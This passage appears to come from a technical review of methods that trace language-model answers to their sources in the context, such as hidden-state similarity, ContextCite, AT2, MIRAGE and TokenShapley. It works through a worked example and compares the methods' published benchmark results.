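The explanations contain useful information, and pairs of words helped most on the yes-or-no questions, where the model has to compare two things. But the test had 50 questions, so the difference between 84% and 72% is only six questions. The researchers also chose each method's cut-off to give the best accuracy on the same examples, so all the explanations would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

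Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and none of the explanations could show this. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model had learned where answers usually appear.

They did not test closeness between hidden states, but the same procedure would work for it. In van Aken and colleagues' chart, "Emily is a wolf" lies away from the question, so a reader who trusted the chart would predict that changing "wolf" to "sheep" leaves the answer at "cats". If the model makes the deduction, the answer becomes "wolves" and the prediction fails. A program generates bAbI's stories, so researchers could repeat this edit on thousands of questions and count how often closeness correctly predicts whether the answer changes.

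## Tracing sources in current language models: similarity against other methods

Researchers have since used closeness between hidden states again, this time to add citations to language models' answers. Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, noticed that models answering from a document often copy factual phrases word for word and join them with "glue text" of their own. They proposed that the hidden states record where each phrase came from, and that cosine similarity can recover this information.

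### Matching the answer's words to the document

Their method puts the document, the question and the finished answer into one prompt, runs the model over it once, and saves the hidden states of one layer. It then works in four steps:

1. Compare every answer token with every document token. An answer token counts as copied if its cosine similarity with some document token exceeds a threshold.
2. For a copied phrase, average the hidden states of its tokens.
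3. Find the document tokens most similar to this average. These are the anchors.
4. Average the hidden states in windows of text around each anchor, up to a maximum length, and return the window most similar to the phrase.

If the document consists of separate passages, each passage gets the score of its best window. When Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, they used the layer halfway up the model because, they report, Phukan and colleagues had found that the middle layers work well across different models.

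Unlike the method van Aken and colleagues proposed, this one matches the answer to the text and doesn't use the question's hidden states. For Emily's question, it would compare the answer "cats" with the context and presumably return "Wolves are afraid of cats". It would probably miss "Emily is a wolf", which contains no part of the answer, unless the model wrote out its reasoning and mentioned the wolf.

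Two occurrences of "cats" also have similar hidden states simply because they are the same word. A text search would find the same sentence. Hidden states can improve on text search only when the word occurs in several places or the model has paraphrased.

A left-to-right model chooses "cats" using the hidden state of the token before it. The hidden state at "cats" is computed only after that choice, so its similarity to the document can't have caused the choice, although it can affect the words that follow. The similarity may still indicate where the word came from.

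Phukan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In QuoteSum, people wrote answers by combining quotations from several passages, and labels record the source of each quotation. For Verifiability-Granular (Veri-gran), the researchers added token-level labels to answers from commercial AI search engines. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original results. On QuoteSum, the method picked the labelled passage in 90.0% of cases with a Mistral model and 89.2% with a Yi model. On Veri-gran, the figures were 77.7% and 77.6%. Ding and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 90.6% on QuoteSum and 62.1% on Veri-gran.

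The model under test did not write the answers in either dataset. Its hidden states show how it represents someone else's text, so a high score can't show which passages a model relies on when it writes its own answers. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and compare their method with human labels only on answers that the model generated.

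### Removing sentences to see what changes

Another family of methods defines a source's influence by how the model's output changes when the source is removed. One is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and others introduced in 2024. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the approach and uses it as the reference for a method that needs less computation.

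ContextCite first lets the model answer normally. It then removes random sets of sentences, keeping each sentence with probability ½, and records how probable the original answer is each time. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is still there and 0 if not, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the answer. The method fits a linear formula

$$f(v)\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

and reads off $w_i$ as the influence of sentence $i$. In practice it applies a logit transformation to the probabilities first, which stretches the range between 0 and 1 to the whole number line. It usually needs at least 32 runs of the model for each answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used up to 256.

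Leaving out the logit, we can work out the result for Emily's question. Suppose the model answers "cats" with certainty if it has both "Emily is a wolf" ($A$) and "Wolves are afraid of cats" ($B$), and never otherwise. The best linear fit is

$$-\tfrac14+\tfrac12 v_A+\tfrac12 v_B$$

so both facts get ½. If $A$ and $B$ were instead two sentences that each gave the answer outright, the best fit would be

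$$\tfrac14+\tfrac12 v_A+\tfrac12 v_B$$

and again both get ½. These are the same values as the Shapley values in the two cases. ContextCite therefore finds "Emily is a wolf", which matching by similarity would miss, and it also gives credit to duplicated facts. But its weights don't tell a reader whether two facts work together or could replace each other.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time. Instead of looking only at the probability of the answer, their method compares the model's full range of predictions at each word. Let $P_j$ be the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token at position $j$ of the answer with the full context, and $Q_j$ the same without sentence $i$. The score of the sentence is

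$$\sum_j \mathrm{JSD}(P_j\,\Vert\,Q_j),\qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical and at most 1 bit. If the model gave "cats" 0.9 and "wolves" 0.1 with the sentence, and the reverse without it, the score for that word would be about 0.53 bits.

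The score measures the size of a change but not its direction. If removing "Sheep are afraid of wolves" raised the probability of "cats" from 0.6 to 0.9, that sentence would get a positive score even though it had made the answer less likely. ContextCite would give it a negative weight.

If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence. This is better than always citing a sentence, since a model may answer from memory. But a duplicated fact can also leave every score low, and the report would then be wrong.

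The number of runs grows with the number of sentences. MuSiQue's contexts average about 94 sentences, so the method needs less computation there than ContextCite with 256 removals, but more than ContextCite with 32. Li and colleagues counted how often the top-ranked sentence was a labelled supporting fact. On MuSiQue, their method's accuracy was on average about 10.7% higher than that of the other methods they tested, which included ContextCite and Qi and colleagues' gradient method. They did not test similarity between hidden states.

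### Predicting the effect of removal from attention

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own method, AT2, avoids most of these runs by learning how attention relates to the effect of removal. For sentence $s$, let $a_{\ell h}(s)$ be the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the sentence's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The score is a weighted sum over all heads,

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

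with one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, made 32 random removals for each, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the resulting probabilities as well as possible. That takes 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

They judged the scores in two ways, both based on removing sources. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when they remove the $k$ highest-scoring sources. For the linear datamodeling score, they remove random sets of sources and check whether the sum of the remaining scores ranks the outcomes in the right order. A method could do well on the first measure by finding a few decisive sentences and still do badly on the second if its other scores were noise.

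On news summaries and three question-answering datasets, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many removals, and better than gradients or a plain average over all heads. The plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. These results fit the earlier finding that a few selected heads locate relevant passages much better than the average over all heads. They also answer part of the old dispute about attention, because here attention predicts the effect of removing a source, provided that someone first measures which heads are predictive.

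In one example, a model reports the distances of an American footballer's three field goals. A head that looked useful attended to those three numbers in the match report, while two others attended to words that seemed unrelated. The useful head appears to locate text that the model copied, so the example can't show whether AT2 would also find a fact like "Emily is a wolf". AT2 is trained on the effects of removing text, so it could in principle find such facts if some head attends to them when the model writes its answer.

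Ding and colleagues use attention more simply. They average all the heads in one layer, just above the layer they use for hidden-state similarity. For each word of the answer, they keep the two document tokens that get the most attention. This method was about as accurate as hidden-state similarity on QuoteSum and Veri-gran.

They then added a step that uses a parser to find the verb a word depends on and the other words attached to that verb, and pools the evidence for all of them. With this step, the method beat both hidden-state similarity and GPT-4. For the answer "Emily is afraid of cats", the parser would connect "cats" to "Emily", so the evidence for "Emily" might bring in "Emily is a wolf". The method would then cite both supporting facts, but only because "Emily" appears in both the answer and the text. It might cite "Emily is a wolf" even if the model had not used that sentence.

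### Gradients and the words that need a source

MIRAGE, the method of Qi and colleagues, first decides which words of an answer need a source at all. It compares the model's predictions for each word with and without the retrieved documents, and keeps the words where the difference is large. Suppose that without any context the model would have said that Emily is afraid of "spiders". The method then looks for the document tokens that pushed it towards "cats" and away from "spiders":

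$$\text{score}(c)=\big\lVert \nabla_c\big(p(\text{cats})-p(\text{spiders})\big)\big\rVert$$

Here $\nabla_c$ is the gradient with respect to the input vector of document token $c$, and both probabilities come from the run with the documents present. The subtraction helps filter out tokens that only made some animal likely as the next word. But like other simple gradients, the score can be too low when the model is already almost certain.

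MIRAGE's citations for short answers in five languages agreed with human judgements of support 83.4% of the time without tuning, and 86.7% after Qi and colleagues set its threshold on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text implies another agreed with them 84.2% of the time, with help from machine translation.

Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with citations that language models write themselves. They instructed two 2023 models, Zephyr 7B and LLaMA 2 7B, to cite documents in long answers, but 54.5% of Zephyr's sentences and 62.4% of LLaMA 2's had no citation. On such answers, MIRAGE scored an F1 of 45.6 for Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. For LLaMA 2, the scores were much closer, at 27.6 and 26.0. The same 11-billion-parameter model judged these citations, so the scores measure whether the cited documents support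 the answers, not whether the language model used them.

### Nearest neighbours and Shapley values

TokenShapley, a method from Xiao and colleagues, is closer to hidden-state similarity than to removal, despite its name. For every token in the context, it stores the token and the hidden state of the text before it. To trace "cats" in the answer "Emily is afraid of cats", it takes the hidden state of "Emily is afraid of" and looks for the closest stored ones. These might belong to "Wolves are afraid of", followed by "cats", and "Sheep are afraid of", followed by "wolves".

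This gives a crude predictor that outputs the token stored with the nearest hidden state. The method uses Shapley values to measure how much each stored token helps this predictor output "cats". If "Wolves are afraid of" is nearest, "cats" gets 1 and "wolves" gets 0. If "Sheep are afraid of" is nearest, "cats" gets ½, because it produces the right prediction when added before "wolves", and "wolves" gets −½. So "Wolves are afraid of cats" scores higher than the sentence about sheep, whichever of the two is closer to the answer.

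A context token can have a positive value only if it is identical to the answer token. This is an advantage on datasets of quotations, where the source contains the same words as the answer, but it also means that no word of "Emily is a wolf" can receive credit for the answer "cats".

The stored hidden states come from just before each token, which is the right point for explaining why the model chose it. But the Shapley values describe the nearest-neighbour predictor, because the calculation removes tokens from the store and never from the language model's prompt. The values are informative about the language model only if it works like the nearest-neighbour predictor. The stored hidden states may also come from a separate, smaller model, since the paper's memory estimate is based on vectors of 768 numbers, while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama have 4,096.

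### Hidden-state similarity in direct comparisons

Xiao and colleagues compared their own version of Phukan and colleagues' method with ContextCite and TokenShapley. In the results below, they ran ContextCite with 64 removals, but not on the two datasets that need sources for single phrases.

| Dataset and score | Type of measure | Model | Hidden-state similarity | ContextCite | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
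| QuoteSum, % correct passage | Labelled evidence | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | – | 92.5 |
| QuoteSum, % correct passage | Labelled evidence | Mistral-7B | 80.7 | – | 92.2 |
| QuoteSum, % correct passage | Labelled evidence | Yi-6B | 75.6 | – | 91.3 |
| Veri-gran, % correct passage | Labelled evidence | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8 | – | 82.2 |
| Veri-gran, % correct passage | Labelled evidence | Mistral-7B | 71.3 | – | 84.8 |
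| Veri-gran, % correct passage | Labelled evidence | Yi-6B | 61.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Key–value lookup, % correct | Labelled evidence | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Key–value lookup, % correct | Labelled evidence | Mistral-7B | 73.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural Questions, F1 of top five sentences | Labelled evidence | Not stated | 0.178 | 0.405 | 0.417 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, drop in log-probability | Effect of removal | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 1.38 | 1.01 |
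| CNN/DailyMail summaries, drop in log-probability | Effect of removal | Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 1.48 | 1.33 |

Hidden-state similarity comes last in every row. However, these runs scored 6 to 16 points below the figures that Phukan and colleagues reported for Mistral and Yi on QuoteSum and Veri-gran. Against the original figures, TokenShapley's lead shrinks to about 2 points on QuoteSum and 7 on Veri-gran. Xiao and colleagues print both sets of figures without explaining the difference. The accuracy of hidden-state similarity may depend heavily on settings such as the layer and the window length.

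The key–value task is a useful check because it is easy. The context is a list of random pairs, and the method has to find the pair that the answer came from. A plain text search gets every case right, but hidden-state similarity failed on about a quarter of them with Mistral. A method meant to trace copied text should be able to do this, even though random strings are unusual text and averaging the hidden states of their tokens may lose what distinguishes one string from another.

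Xiao and colleagues also tested a general text-embedding model from OpenAI, which converts each source and the answer into single vectors and has no access to the model that wrote the answer. It scored 53.4% on QuoteSum but 70.1% on Veri-gran, about the same as hidden-state similarity with Llama and well above the result with Yi. A score of around 70% on Veri-gran is therefore not evidence that a method has identified the source from a model's inner workings.

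Only the last two rows bear on faithfulness. If the logarithms are natural, removing the sentences selected by similarity cut the probability of Mistral's summary by about a quarter, while removing those selected by ContextCite cut it by more than three quarters. ContextCite has an advantage in this test because its weights are fitted to the effects of removal, but TokenShapley, which has no such advantage, also clearly beat similarity. The gaps were smaller with Llama. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to question answering, because a news summary draws on many sentences, while an answer like "cats" depends on two.

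Embedding similarity and gradients also rank documents differently when researchers use them to trace a model's output to its training data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found almost no correlation between the two rankings. This suggests that at least one of the methods is a poor guide to influence, but they didn't retrain any model without the top-ranked documents, so their result doesn't show which.

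### When support and influence come apart

Labelled evidence shows whether a passage supports an answer, and removing the passage shows whether the answer would have changed without it. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a document states a fact that the model also learned in training. Citing that sentence gets a perfect score on labelled evidence, but removing it may not change the answer. In that case, ContextCite would give the sentence little weight and score lower on labelled evidence, even though the answer didn't depend on the sentence. Basu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for ATTNATTRIB on several extractive benchmarks, but the attention head it uses points to where the answer should be even when the model answers from memory.

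The two measures also differ when a model answers incorrectly. If a model answers "lectures" because it relied on the wrong sentence, a faithful method should cite that sentence, but that citation counts as an error against the labels.

The results on Natural Questions may partly reflect this difference. The labels cover only the paragraph that human annotators chose as the answer, and about two thirds of the sentences in ContextCite's top five lay outside it. Some of these sentences were probably mistakes, but others may have influenced the model, for instance by identifying the person the article is about. The labels don't distinguish these cases.

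Qi and colleagues give an example in which support is easily confused with influence. When asked about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. One retrieved document says that entering a code on a keypad should stop a siren that has gone off by accident. Zephyr cited this document, and the model that judges support accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found no source for the sentence.

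Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, because stopping an alarm is not the same as preventing one. That is a good reason to say that the document doesn't support the sentence, but not that Zephyr didn't use the document. The answer mentions the code and the keypad, which suggests that Zephyr garbled what it had read. MIRAGE compared Zephyr's predictions with and without the documents, but it kept the earlier words of the answer, and after "entering the code on the", a model hardly needs a document to predict "keypad". Generating a new answer without that document would have been a better test of whether Zephyr used it.
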